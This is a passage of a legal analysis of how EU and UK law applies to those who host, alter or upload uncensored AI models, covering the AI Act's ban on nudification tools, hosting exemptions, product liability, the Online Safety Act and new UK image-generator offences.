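The Digital Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, except where national law permits this, for example for police investigations. Both took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms.

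The Act bans only some of the systems that could make such images. A provider may not supply a system intended to make them. It also may not supply a system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards if the images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and users can get them without significant technical modification. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the images and correct misuse that people observe or report.

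Regulators and courts can look for guidance in the regulation's recitals, which explain its articles but are not binding on their own. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces a list of possible safeguards that includes training a model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, restricting use and detecting abuse. A host who chooses an image model without refusals can therefore comply if the remaining safeguards work well enough. A host who makes an uncensored image generator available to anyone, with no filter, almost certainly would not comply.

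The paid service must meet this standard if it offers images, video or audio. If it sells only text, the ban does not apply, however sexual the text is. This is a large gap in a rule about safeguards, and it exists because the EU was responding to "nudification" apps rather than uncensored models. The Act has no equivalent ban on systems that write malware or fraud scripts.

For the free public site, the outcome depends on whether its owner is a provider. If not, only the ban on *using* a system could apply, and that covers deployers who use it for the purpose of making the prohibited material. An owner who offers a general image generator doesn't have that purpose, even if some visitors do. The ban is much more likely to cover an owner who promises to undress anyone in a photograph.

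A visitor who makes such an image in private may also fall outside the AI Act's ban, because someone acting in a personal, non-professional capacity is not a deployer. National criminal law can still apply to making the image.

The uploader's position is uncertain for a different reason: the ban applies to AI systems, and a file of weights without an interface is normally only a model. But the recital mentions open-source releases when explaining what corrective measures are reasonable, so the legislators evidently expected the ban to cover some of them. A downloadable program with an image generator inside is probably a system. Weights alone are a less clear case, partly because current definitions leave the boundaries of a system uncertain, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* points out. Even if a release counts as a system, a hobbyist could argue that publishing it was not a commercial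 activity.

Under the recital, providers who keep control of a system through a website should do more, including providing ways to track and report misuse while respecting privacy law. A host can update a filter quickly, but once other people have downloaded a model, its uploader can't change their copies.

### Who enforces the rules?

Only the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

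National market surveillance authorities, which check that products meet EU rules, enforce most of the rules on AI systems. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office enforces them instead when the same company or group developed both the model and the system, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. A national authority would therefore normally oversee the free public site and the paid service. If the paid service's operator altered its model enough to become the model's provider, the AI Office would probably regulate both the model and the service.

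The maximum fines are much lower for small businesses than for large ones. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the limits as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for breaking the ban, and €15 million or 3 per cent for failing to mark output. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A paid service with an annual turnover of €200,000 could therefore be fined at most €14,000 for breaking the ban and €6,000 for failing to mark its output.

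Someone who is not running a business could face a higher maximum fine than a small company. The percentages apply only to undertakings, and the lower maximum applies only to small and medium-sized enterprises. If the owner of a free public site counted as a provider but not as a business, the maximum fine for breaking the ban would be €35 million. Penalties must be proportionate, so no authority could justify a fine close to that, but the Act sets no fixed lower maximum for the owner.

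Small businesses also lose the lower limit on fines if they become providers of a general-purpose model. The Commission can then fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. A small company that alters a model therefore has a financial as well as a regulatory reason to stay below the threshold at which it becomes the model's provider.

An order could matter more to a small host than a fine. National authorities can require a provider to fix a system or withdraw it from the market. EU product law also lets them demand information to find out who owns a website. If there is a serious risk and no other effective way to address it, they can have internet companies restrict access to the site.

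## What do EU platform and product liability rules add?

The AI Act gives regulators powers over a host, but it doesn't give an injured person a claim for compensation. Two other EU laws affect such claims. The Digital Services Act (DSA) protects services that store other people's content, but it probably doesn't protect a host from claims over what its model writes. The new Product Liability Directive makes businesses pay for some injuries caused by defective software, even if they were careful. It applies to the paid service from 9 December 2026, but doesn't cover most unpaid operators or compensate people who have only lost money.

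### Is a model's answer something the user stored?

Under Article 6 of the DSA, a service that stores information provided by a user, at that user's request, is not liable for it unless the service knows the content is illegal and fails to remove or block it promptly. In a claim for damages, the service can also lose this protection if it knew of facts that made the illegality apparent.

The user clearly provides the prompt and any photograph they upload. The model's answer is different, because the user asks for it but usually doesn't know what it will contain. Under a recital to the DSA, hosts' liability exemption doesn't cover information that comes from the service itself, and case law points the same way. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace could lose protection by helping sellers improve how their offers looked, which is less than writing the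 whole text, as a model does.

Hacker, Engel and Mauer reached this conclusion in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), arguing that people who prompt a model request information and can hardly be said to provide it. As under Section 230, the argument is weaker when a user pastes in an accusation and asks for a translation.

The European Commission has dealt with chatbots mainly as parts of larger services. In 2024 it asked Bing, Google Search and six social media platforms how they were managing the risks of generative AI, and in January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over sexual images made with Grok. Both actions relied on duties that apply only to the largest platforms and search engines, so they don't settle how Article 6 applies to a small chatbot site.

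The DSA covers only services "normally provided for remuneration", so it may not cover a free public site with no advertisements and no business behind it. Advertising income counts as remuneration, and in *McFadden* (2016) free Wi-Fi that a shop offered to attract customers also met the test. The site's owner could argue that "normally" refers to the type of service, since many chatbot providers charge, but being covered by the DSA would bring duties as well as protection.

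### The duties of a hosting service

A chatbot that stores nothing for its users is probably not a hosting service, so it has neither the protection nor the duties of one. But many sites do more than answer prompts. If the DSA applies to the free public site, and the site lets users upload photographs or publish images in a gallery, it is a hosting service for that material.

Every hosting service must name a contact point, explain its content rules in its terms, and give people an easy way to report illegal content. It must give users reasons when it removes their material, and tell the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A service based outside the EU needs a legal representative in an EU country. Fines can reach 6 per cent of annual worldwide turnover.

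Small firms get only limited relief. A business with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets doesn't have to publish transparency reports. If it lets users share content with the public, it is also exempt from most of the additional rules for online platforms, including those on internal complaints and protecting children. It still has to accept reports of illegal content, and it must act on them to keep its protection from liability.

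A report gives the service knowledge if a careful operator could see from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the content is illegal. A woman's report would probably meet this test if it identifies a sexual image of her in the gallery and explains that she never consented. If the site's own model made the image, she could also argue that Article 6 never protected the site, even though a user chose to publish the image.

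Data protection law may also override hosting protection. In *Russmedia* (December 2025), the Court of Justice considered an anonymous classified advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. It held that the website hosting the advertisement was responsible for the personal data in it and could not avoid that responsibility by relying on the earlier EU hosting rules, which Article 6 replaced. The same reasoning could apply to a site with a gallery of generated images of real people.

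### The Munich injunction against Google

In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews generated a summary about a Munich publisher's online shop in response to a search for the shop and the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The summary described the shop as known for dubious practices and linked it to other companies and to subscription traps. None of the cited web pages made that link. The publisher and a related company complained by letter, email and Google's online form. Google asked for more information three weeks later, and the companies went to court.

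On 28 May the regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court treated the AI summary as Google's own statement and refused it Article 6 protection. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the court's three reasons: the AI used its own words and structure, it made claims that appeared in none of its sources, and treating the summary like a list of search results would have left the publisher without a remedy, because it could not sue the owners of the cited pages over something they had never written.

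Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. DW reports that the court rejected this argument because the summary was complete in itself and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. That reasoning would make it hard for a host to rely on a general warning that its model makes mistakes.

The ruling is a preliminary injunction from a trial court, and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that Google plans to appeal. The court ordered no damages. German law allows an injunction against someone who violates another's rights even if they were not at fault, and LG München I noted that the DSA lets courts issue such orders even against protected services. Losing Article 6 protection therefore matters more when a claimant seeks damages. The court left open whether Google had to check its summaries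 before receiving a complaint, since the publisher had already complained.

### Does the ruling reach someone else's model?

In *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, Stanciuc (2026) suggests that the ruling could affect every AI answer engine if it stands. An important difference between Google and small hosts is that many small hosts neither trained nor named the model they run.

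The court held Google responsible because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users, and was the only party with influence over the service and its algorithms. The owner of the free public site also introduced a model and offers it to users. The owner has less influence than Google had, since a developer trained the model and a modifier changed how it responds. But the owner chose the model, and only the owner can give it standing instructions and filter what it writes for the site's visitors.

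The court's concern about leaving victims without a remedy applies even more strongly to a small host, because the modifier may be anonymous and the developer never offered the altered version to anyone. If the host weren't responsible, a person the model falsely accused might have nobody to sue. A German court would therefore probably extend the reasoning to the free public site, at least after a complaint.

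The host's best counterargument is that a downloaded chatbot's answers are harder to check than Google's summaries. The court thought Google could compare each summary with the pages it drew on, but a downloaded chatbot often cites no pages. This is a fair reason not to expect a host to verify answers in advance, but it does little to justify ignoring a complaint, since the host can block answers about the person who complained. The ruling also gives little help to a claimant if the user dictated the accusation and the model only improved the grammar.

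The owner of an open home server offered nothing to the public, so an older line of German cases fits better. In 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in the case of a man whose poorly secured home Wi-Fi was used by a stranger to share music. It held that he didn't owe damages but could be ordered to prevent it from happening again. Germany's parliament largely abolished such orders against Wi-Fi operators in 2017, but that reform covers internet access, not AI models, so a claimant could plausibly ask a court to make the server's owner set a password.

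Other German trial courts have mostly gone the same way:

| Court and date | What happened | Result | Relevance to a small host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel, February 2024 | A business directory's software wrongly reported that a company faced deletion for lack of assets | Operator directly responsible | Automation was no excuse, though the software was not generative AI |
| Frankfurt, September 2025 | A doctors' association challenged a medical AI Overview under competition law | Google won | The court did not find the overview false when read as a whole |
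| Hamburg, September 2025 | Grok falsely stated that a campaign group received public money | Injunction against xAI | xAI had both developed and branded the model |
| Munich, November 2025 | ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics after simple prompts | OpenAI liable, not its users | The court relied partly on OpenAI's choice of training data |

The lyrics case helps a host who downloaded a model, because that host didn't choose the training data. But the court also found that the model contained copies of the lyrics, so anyone who copies such weights, including the uploader, could face a copyright problem. None of these four courts decided a case against someone running another person's model, and courts elsewhere in the EU don't have to follow them.

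### When software counts as a product

The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985. Both versions impose strict liability on manufacturers, but lawyers disputed whether the old rules covered software. Januschewsky explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that the new rules do, whether customers install the software or use it through the cloud. Januschewsky, an Austrian who builds software, thinks the Directive matters more to small software firms than the AI Act does. That is probably right for the paid service if it sells only text, since the AI Act imposes relatively few obligations on it.

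The Directive doesn't treat information as a product. BVMed (2026), a German medical technology association, notes that the German bill covered AI systems but not the mere content of digital files, such as e-books, or pure source code. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), a newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product. A host would compare its chatbot's answers to that advice. The claimant would reply that the newspaper only carried the advice, while the chatbot software generates its answers, so the fault lies in how the product works. The claimant's argument seems better, but no court has ruled on it under the new Directive.

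Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer or supplier acts outside a commercial activity. The exemption is meant to prevent incalculable liability from stifling community projects, according to heise online's *Update for liability law*. Someone who uploads weights as a hobby would usually be exempt, provided the licence is open enough and the weights count as software. Supplying software free of charge can still be a commercial activity. Januschewsky suspects that offering a free tool on a company's website would be, and supplying software in exchange for personal data generally is.

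The owner of the free public site is probably outside the Directive because it applies only to products supplied or first used in the course of a commercial activity. The owner could still have duties under the AI Act, because putting a system into service does not have to be commercial.

The paid service cannot use the open-source exemption or pass responsibility back to an unpaid developer. Under the Directive's recitals, a manufacturer can be liable for defects in free software that it builds into a commercial product.

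### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. If product safety law sets no threshold for the product, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

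Unlike the Commission's test for general-purpose models, this test doesn't depend on computing power, and removing refusals clearly increases risk. It is less certain whether the developer foresaw the change. A careful developer of an open-weight model will have considered the possible removal of refusals in its risk assessment. Read literally, the definition would then excuse the modifier because the developer had been careful, which makes little sense as policy. A court might avoid this result by asking whether the developer had planned for the altered version as a use of its product, rather than merely recognised the danger.

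This argument doesn't help the paid service. The service supplies its own chatbot under its own name, so it is a manufacturer whether or not the modification was substantial. That question matters more for a business that sells only the altered weights.

### Which injuries count, and how claimants prove them

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), compensation for pain and suffering still depends on national law. In Germany, the reform removes the €500 deductible for property damage and the cap on total liability for personal injuries.

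Under the Directive's recitals, purely financial loss and invasions of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves. The retired teacher who lost $20,000 to a phone script would therefore have no product claim in the EU either. A person whose face appears in a sexual image would have a claim only if the image caused a medically diagnosable injury or another kind of damage the Directive lists.

The Directive is more favorable to someone whom a user physically injures with a model's help. The victim doesn't have to be a customer or prove that the host owed them a duty of care. Proving that duty would be a major obstacle in the United States. A court also cannot reduce the manufacturer's liability merely because a third person's act contributed to the damage. The victim still has to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, and national courts may decide that the user's deliberate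 crime breaks the causal link.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the manufacturer presented the product and which uses and misuses were foreseeable. A label reading "no refusals" lowers what a customer can expect, but a warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe.

Claimants also get help with evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are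 likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

The Directive only requires a party to disclose evidence it has, so a host with a "zero retention" policy may be protected from one presumption. But the lack of logs may also harm the host, because it has no record to challenge a customer's screenshot.

### How far member states have got

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. The original text applied it to products placed on the market after that date, but Reed Smith reports that a correction changed this to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. Earlier products remain under the old rules.

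By Reed Smith's count, three countries (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had finished adopting their national laws in August 2026, twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and Januschewsky reports that the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria's government had consulted on a draft but had no bill before parliament on 4 December.

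If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, its residents are worse off until it does. Individuals generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private business, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Someone injured by the paid service in Austria might therefore have to argue that the old law already covered software, while someone in Germany would not.

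National rules may also differ somewhat even after countries have implemented the Directive. Finland and Sweden, for example, have proposed easier tests for when technical complexity leads to a presumption. Reed Smith questions whether the Directive allows this, because it generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

### An injured customer in Germany

Suppose the paid service launches a new altered model in January 2027 and sells subscriptions in Germany. A freelance translator in Cologne asks it for a quick way to lose weight. It recommends a dangerous dose of a prescription drug, although the original model would have refused to suggest any dose. She takes it, spends a week in hospital and loses €3,000 in earnings.

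German law would apply because she lives in Germany and the service sold its product there. The new law covers the model because of its launch date, and the service is the model's manufacturer. She could clearly claim compensation for physical injury, and any clause in the service's terms excluding this liability would be invalid.

The parties would dispute whether the model was defective. The service would argue that she bought a model advertised as unrestricted, and that its answer was information, not a product. She would reply that the original model was a safer alternative, and that people can expect software sold to the public not to recommend a dangerous dose. The AI Act does not require a text chatbot to refuse such a request, so she could not rely on a breach of it to establish a presumption of defect. She could ask the court to order disclosure of any tests comparing the model before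 and after the alteration. Those tests might be the best evidence in the case, because they would show that the service knew which refusals it had removed.

She would then have to show that the answer caused her to take that dose. Her saved conversation and the time of her hospital admission would help. The service might argue that she was partly to blame for following medical advice from an uncensored chatbot, and the court could reduce her compensation. If the court valued her pain and suffering at €5,000 and found her a quarter to blame, she would receive three-quarters of €8,000, or €6,000. Her health insurer could try to recover the hospital costs separately.

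If the same model ran on the free public site, she would probably have no claim under the Directive, because the site isn't commercial. She would then have to prove that the site's owner had been careless.

### What fault-based law must still cover

The European Commission tried to make that easier in September 2022 by proposing an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it expected no agreement and planned to drop the proposal, which it formally withdrew later that year.

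National law therefore decides claims over fraud losses, false accusations and invasions of privacy, as well as nearly all claims against unpaid hosts, and the results can vary widely. German negligence law protects health, property and personality rights, among others, but normally doesn't cover purely financial loss. A fraud victim there would usually have to show that the host intentionally helped with the fraud or intentionally caused harm in a way that offends public morals. French law generally requires anyone whose fault causes damage to compensate for it, including financial loss. The retired teacher would therefore have a better chance against the owner of the free public site in France than in Germany or most American states, though a French court would still require proof that leaving the model unfiltered was a fault and caused the loss.

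## When does UK law regulate a host, and when is hosting a crime?

UK law is much stricter about hosting an image generator than about hosting a text chatbot. The UK's main online safety law doesn't cover a standalone chatbot that writes only text, however dangerous its answers. A host whose model makes pornographic images must check users' ages, and since 29 June 2026 it has been a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to supply a tool for making fake sexual images of real people. These rules apply to unpaid hosts as well as businesses, so the owner of the free public site can't escape them by arguing that the site isn't a commercial activity, though that argument might work under EU law.

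### Which chatbots does the Online Safety Act cover?

The Online Safety Act 2023 covers user-to-user services, where people can encounter content that other users have created or uploaded. It also covers search services, which search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornography themselves. An individual can be the provider of a service, and the Act has no general exemption for small or free services. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

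According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot falls outside the Online Safety Act only if it meets all three of these conditions: people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it can't generate pornographic content.

A host can fail either of the first two conditions by adding a common feature. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) gives as examples group chats with a bot, libraries of chatbots that users have made for one another, and answers drawn from live web results. The free public site would become a user-to-user service if it let visitors share their images in a gallery, and the paid service would become a search service if it let its model search the web. Either would then have to assess the risk of illegal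 content, take proportionate steps to reduce it, and deal with reports and complaints.

Those duties may not cover what the model produces. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* points out that a user-to-user service only has to act on content from its users, and that the output of a chatbot controlled by the provider is not user content. The duties apply to an illegal image that a visitor shares in the gallery, but they might not apply to the same image while only the person who requested it can see it.

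The open home server could count as a user-to-user service by accident, because strangers can load models onto it and Ofcom treats a site as user-to-user if people can upload chatbots for others. But the Act covers a service only if it has a significant number of UK users, has the UK as a target market, or poses a material risk of significant harm to people in the UK. One unadvertised machine is unlikely to meet any of these conditions.

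### Pornographic images and age checks

An uncensored image model will usually fail Ofcom's third condition, because nothing stops it from producing pornography when a user asks. A chatbot that writes explicit stories also seems to fail the condition as Ofcom words it, but the Act's pornography rules don't apply to content that consists only of text. They would apply if the host had a synthetic voice read the same stories aloud.

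Under the Act, material that a tool generates in response to a prompt counts as published or displayed, even if only the user who entered the prompt sees it, and only for a moment. A host therefore can't avoid the rules by arguing that it never published an image. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* (2025) explains that the Act treats whoever makes the tool available as controlling what it generates. For pornography, this makes the person offering the model to users responsible, regardless of who trained or altered it. Courts in the United States and Germany are still working out who is responsible.

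It is less clear whether the ability to generate pornography is enough to trigger the duties. They apply where pornographic content "is published or displayed" on a service, which suggests that somebody has to generate some first. Ofcom's more cautious guidance advises the provider of a general tool to find out whether it can produce pornography and, if so, to consider safeguards that would keep it outside the rules. Providers could, for example, block certain prompts, detect explicit output before the user sees it, or remove pornography from the training data. If the free public site has no filters, the ambiguity hardly matters, because a visitor will soon use it to generate pornography.

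A provider covered by the rules must use age checks that are "highly effective" at telling children from adults, so that children can't normally encounter the material. It must also keep a written record of its methods and of how it considered users' privacy, and publish a summary. These duties took effect on 17 January 2025. They apply only to services that have a significant number of UK users or target the UK, because the wider test based on harm doesn't apply to this part of the Act.

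The free public site might have too few British visitors to be covered, though an owner who keeps no records would struggle to show this. If it is covered, the owner can comply by checking visitors' ages and can then let adults generate any lawful pornography. These rules don't require the owner to restore the model's refusals.

### The power to regulate other AI services

A text chatbot that works alone therefore remains outside the Act. The standalone Grok app, a much larger service, was also outside it. According to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, Ofcom decided in February 2026 not to investigate xAI, which provides the app, while it continued to investigate the social network X. The following month, the government acknowledged in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) that the Act did not regulate AI services that answer only from their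 own model and don't let users share content.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government the power to close this gap. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, and the power took effect the same day. The responsible minister can amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from people using AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences". An *AI service* is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if only part of the service does so.

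Regulations could require such services to assess and reduce risks, handle reports and complaints, and report child sexual abuse material. They could also let Ofcom demand information from them and fine them. The definition is wide enough to cover every host, including the open home server, but regulations can exempt particular kinds of service. The definition wouldn't cover the uploader, who publishes a file but doesn't run a service.

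The Online Safety Act's list of priority offences includes fraud, terrorism and child sexual abuse, but not hacking. New duties could therefore require the owner of the free public site to reduce the risk that visitors will use it to write a script for phone fraud. The duties would do less about malware unless the regulations also covered it as illegal content. They would not get the retired teacher's money back either, because the Act gives victims no general right to sue.

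The government has not yet made any regulations. On 8 December 2026, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) announced a consultation on which services to cover and what to require of them. The consultation includes image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. It closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Until then, a small host can't know whether it will have duties or an exemption.

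Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations but normally can't amend them, so ministers have a lot of control over the details. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* reports one critic's objection to using such wide powers for this purpose.

### Did Parliament create a chatbot offence?

Law firms' accounts differ on whether the 2026 Act also made it a crime to supply a chatbot that produces certain illegal content. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026 intimate image abuse and AI risks* and Wiggin both describe such an offence. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), published five weeks after the Act became law, lists the new offences without mentioning it.

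The text of the Act supports Osborne Clarke. Wiggin describes the chatbot offence alongside the power over AI services and a change to companies' criminal liability, but the part of the Act that contains the power and the liability change has no chatbot offence.

The two firms were probably describing an earlier version of the bill. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* reports that the House of Lords voted for a chatbot offence on 18 March 2026 and that the government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. The December consultation fits this explanation, since it treats standalone chatbots as a gap the government still has to close.

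### The two image-generator offences

The Act does contain two offences that concern image generators. Both amend the Sexual Offences Act 2003 and apply in England and Wales.

| | Child sexual abuse image-generators (section 72) | Generators of purported intimate images (section 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply one | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply one, but not possessing it |
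| Connection to the images | Someone made or adapted the thing for use in creating them | A reasonable person would consider that the accused made, adapted, supplied or offered it for that use |
| Main defence | A possessor or supplier did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect | The accused took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without the consent of the person shown |
| Maximum sentence | Five years | Three years |
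| In force | Not as of 28 July 2026 | Since 29 June 2026 |

In both offences, a "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so an uploader's weights and a host's website can both qualify. The EU's ban on similar tools less clearly covers weights, because it applies to AI systems.

A purported intimate image is, roughly, a realistic fake that appears to show a real adult naked, partly naked or in a sexual act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*, new offences concerning such images took effect on 6 February 2026. It is now a crime to create one without consent or to ask someone else to. The user of a private image generator can therefore commit an offence without publishing the result. The US Take It Down Act would not cover this.

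Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, section 72 takes effect only when ministers bring it into force by regulations, and the official text still showed it as pending in late July. But Osborne Clarke notes that it was already illegal to make, possess or distribute AI-generated child sexual abuse images. A host who knowingly stores or sends them can be prosecuted under those older laws.

Both offences can apply outside England and Wales if the accused is a UK national or a UK company. If a company commits either offence, a director or manager who consented to it or connived in it is also guilty. Incorporating the paid service would therefore not protect the person who runs it from prosecution.

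### Is a general model "made or adapted" for abuse images?

Section 72 clearly covers a model trained to produce child sexual abuse images. It is harder to apply to a general image model that can produce them only because it can produce almost anything.

A prosecutor could argue that the modifier, by removing every safeguard, knowingly removed the one that blocked abuse images. The section also covers tools adapted for "facilitating" the creation of the images, and "facilitating" is a broad term. The modifier would reply that making a use possible is different from adapting something for that use. A mechanic who takes the speed limiter off a van makes it more useful for a robbery, but few people would say he had adapted it for robbery.

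The modifier probably has the better argument. English courts usually resolve genuine doubt about a criminal statute in favour of the accused, and section 72 has no reasonable-person test like the one in section 99. Osborne Clarke says section 72 is aimed at models "optimised" to generate the material.

Parliament also considered a broader amendment to the *Crime and Policing Bill*, proposed by Baroness Kidron and others, which would have required every provider of an online service to assess the risk of people using it to create these images. The amendment would have covered general models whatever their makers intended, but it doesn't appear in the enacted section. Its omission is only weak evidence of what the enacted words mean, since Parliament can leave out a proposal for many reasons.

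The answer could depend on the particular model. If a modifier trained it on abuse images, a host who downloads it possesses an illegal image-generator, even if they wanted it to draw landscapes. The host then has to prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. A suggestive name, a label on the download page or a user's complaint could give them cause to suspect. This defence isn't available to someone charged with making or adapting the model.

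A host could also turn an ordinary model into an illegal generator through the service built around it. Standing instructions or preset buttons that produce sexual images of children would be strong evidence that the host had adapted the service for that purpose.

### What would a reasonable person make of an uncensored image site?

Under section 99, the court considers how a reasonable person would see the tool's purpose in all the circumstances, so the host's private intentions aren't decisive. A site with an "undress" button would fail this test even if its owner thought visitors would upload only photographs of themselves.

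It is less clear whether the free public site commits the offence. The site offers general image generation, and the offence covers supplying a thing *for use* as a generator of intimate images. It isn't enough that somebody could use the thing that way, or the offence would cover ordinary photo-editing software. A reasonable person would consider the advertising, the examples on the front page, whether visitors can upload photographs of faces, and what the owner knew about actual use. The word "uncensored" alone is as ambiguous here as it is under US law, but an owner who also allowed photo uploads and displayed a gallery of fake celebrity nudes would have trouble persuading a jury that the site had another purpose.

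If the site counts as a generator, the owner must prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making images without consent. A host who chose an uncensored model and added no filter could not realistically prove this. Asking users to tick a box promising they have consent wouldn't be enough, because much better precautions are available.

Using an uncensored model doesn't automatically defeat the defence, because the host can take steps outside the weights. A host could refuse uploaded photographs of people, block prompts that name real individuals, check images before showing them, require accounts and ban users after complaints. The prosecution would still ask why the host didn't also use an unaltered model, which would have cost nothing. The host's best answer is that the original model also refused lawful nudity, and that filters can separate fictional people from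 real ones more precisely. That answer could succeed if the host had test results showing that the filters worked.

Section 99 is a bigger problem for uploaders than any of the US or EU rules on sexual images. It covers adapting and supplying electronic information, even when the activity isn't commercial. If a reasonable person would see an image model as a generator of intimate images, its uploader must show that they took precautions that still work after publication. Anyone who downloads the model can switch off a filter supplied with it and easily ignore a licence that forbids misuse. The uploader might therefore have to show that they reduced the model's ability to reproduce real people before releasing it, or vetted who could download it. The offence doesn't cover publishing an ordinary text model.

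The owner of an open home server usually doesn't commit this offence. The offence doesn't cover possession, and an owner who meant to use the model privately hasn't obviously supplied it to anyone. That defence would be harder to argue if the owner learned what strangers were making with the model and left the server open.

### The exemption for storing users' information

Both offences include an exemption for internet services that store information for their users. It covers "a service that is made available by means of the internet", so a hobbyist's website can qualify. The provider doesn't commit the offence if a user who is not under its authority or control supplied the information, and if the provider didn't know the information was or contained an image generator and promptly removed or blocked it on finding out.

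The owner of the free public site probably can't use this exemption, because no user of the site supplied the model. The owner chose it from a repository, and the person who published it there has never used the site. The paid service is in an even weaker position because it altered the model itself.

Both operators also run the model and give people its output, whereas the exemption protects a provider only for storing information. The Act has a separate exemption for transmitting users' information, but it doesn't apply if the provider selects or modifies that information. It seems unlikely to cover an image that the host's own machine created, since no user sent that image.

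The exemption could protect the owner of an open home server if a stranger loaded an image generator onto it, because a user supplied the information and the owner may not know about it. Section 72 has another defence for people who receive an image generator without asking for it and don't keep it for an unreasonable time. Both protections depend on the owner acting after finding out, so an owner who finds such a model should not leave it there.

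### Malware and fraud scripts

For text, prosecutors have to rely on older offences. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to supply a program or data believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. The maximum sentence is two years. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the supplier wanted the attack to happen, so this offence is easier to prove than aiding a computer crime in the United States.

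Prosecutors would have difficulty showing what the host believed. A host that never reads requests may have no belief about a particular piece of code. A host that runs a general model may also know that some users are probably criminals without believing that a specific program is likely to be used for hacking. A host would be much easier to prosecute if it advertised a "hacking assistant" to anonymous customers or had seen them discuss attacks, and much harder to prosecute if it were a security firm that supplied only vetted testers.

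The Fraud Act 2006 has a similar offence with a maximum sentence of ten years, but the supplier must know that the article is designed or adapted for fraud, or intend people to use it for fraud. The owner of the free public site had never heard of the person who wrote the bank script, so a conviction would be very unlikely.

### Civil claims and the general hosting defence

People in the UK, as in the United States, rarely owe a duty to stop strangers from harming others. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), young people broke into a disused cinema and started a fire that damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owner was not liable because it hadn't known about earlier trouble there. The owner of an open home server could rely on similar reasoning until someone reported misuse to them. Lord Goff accepted an exception for people who create a source of danger that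 others may foreseeably set off. A claimant would argue that a public model without safeguards is such a danger.

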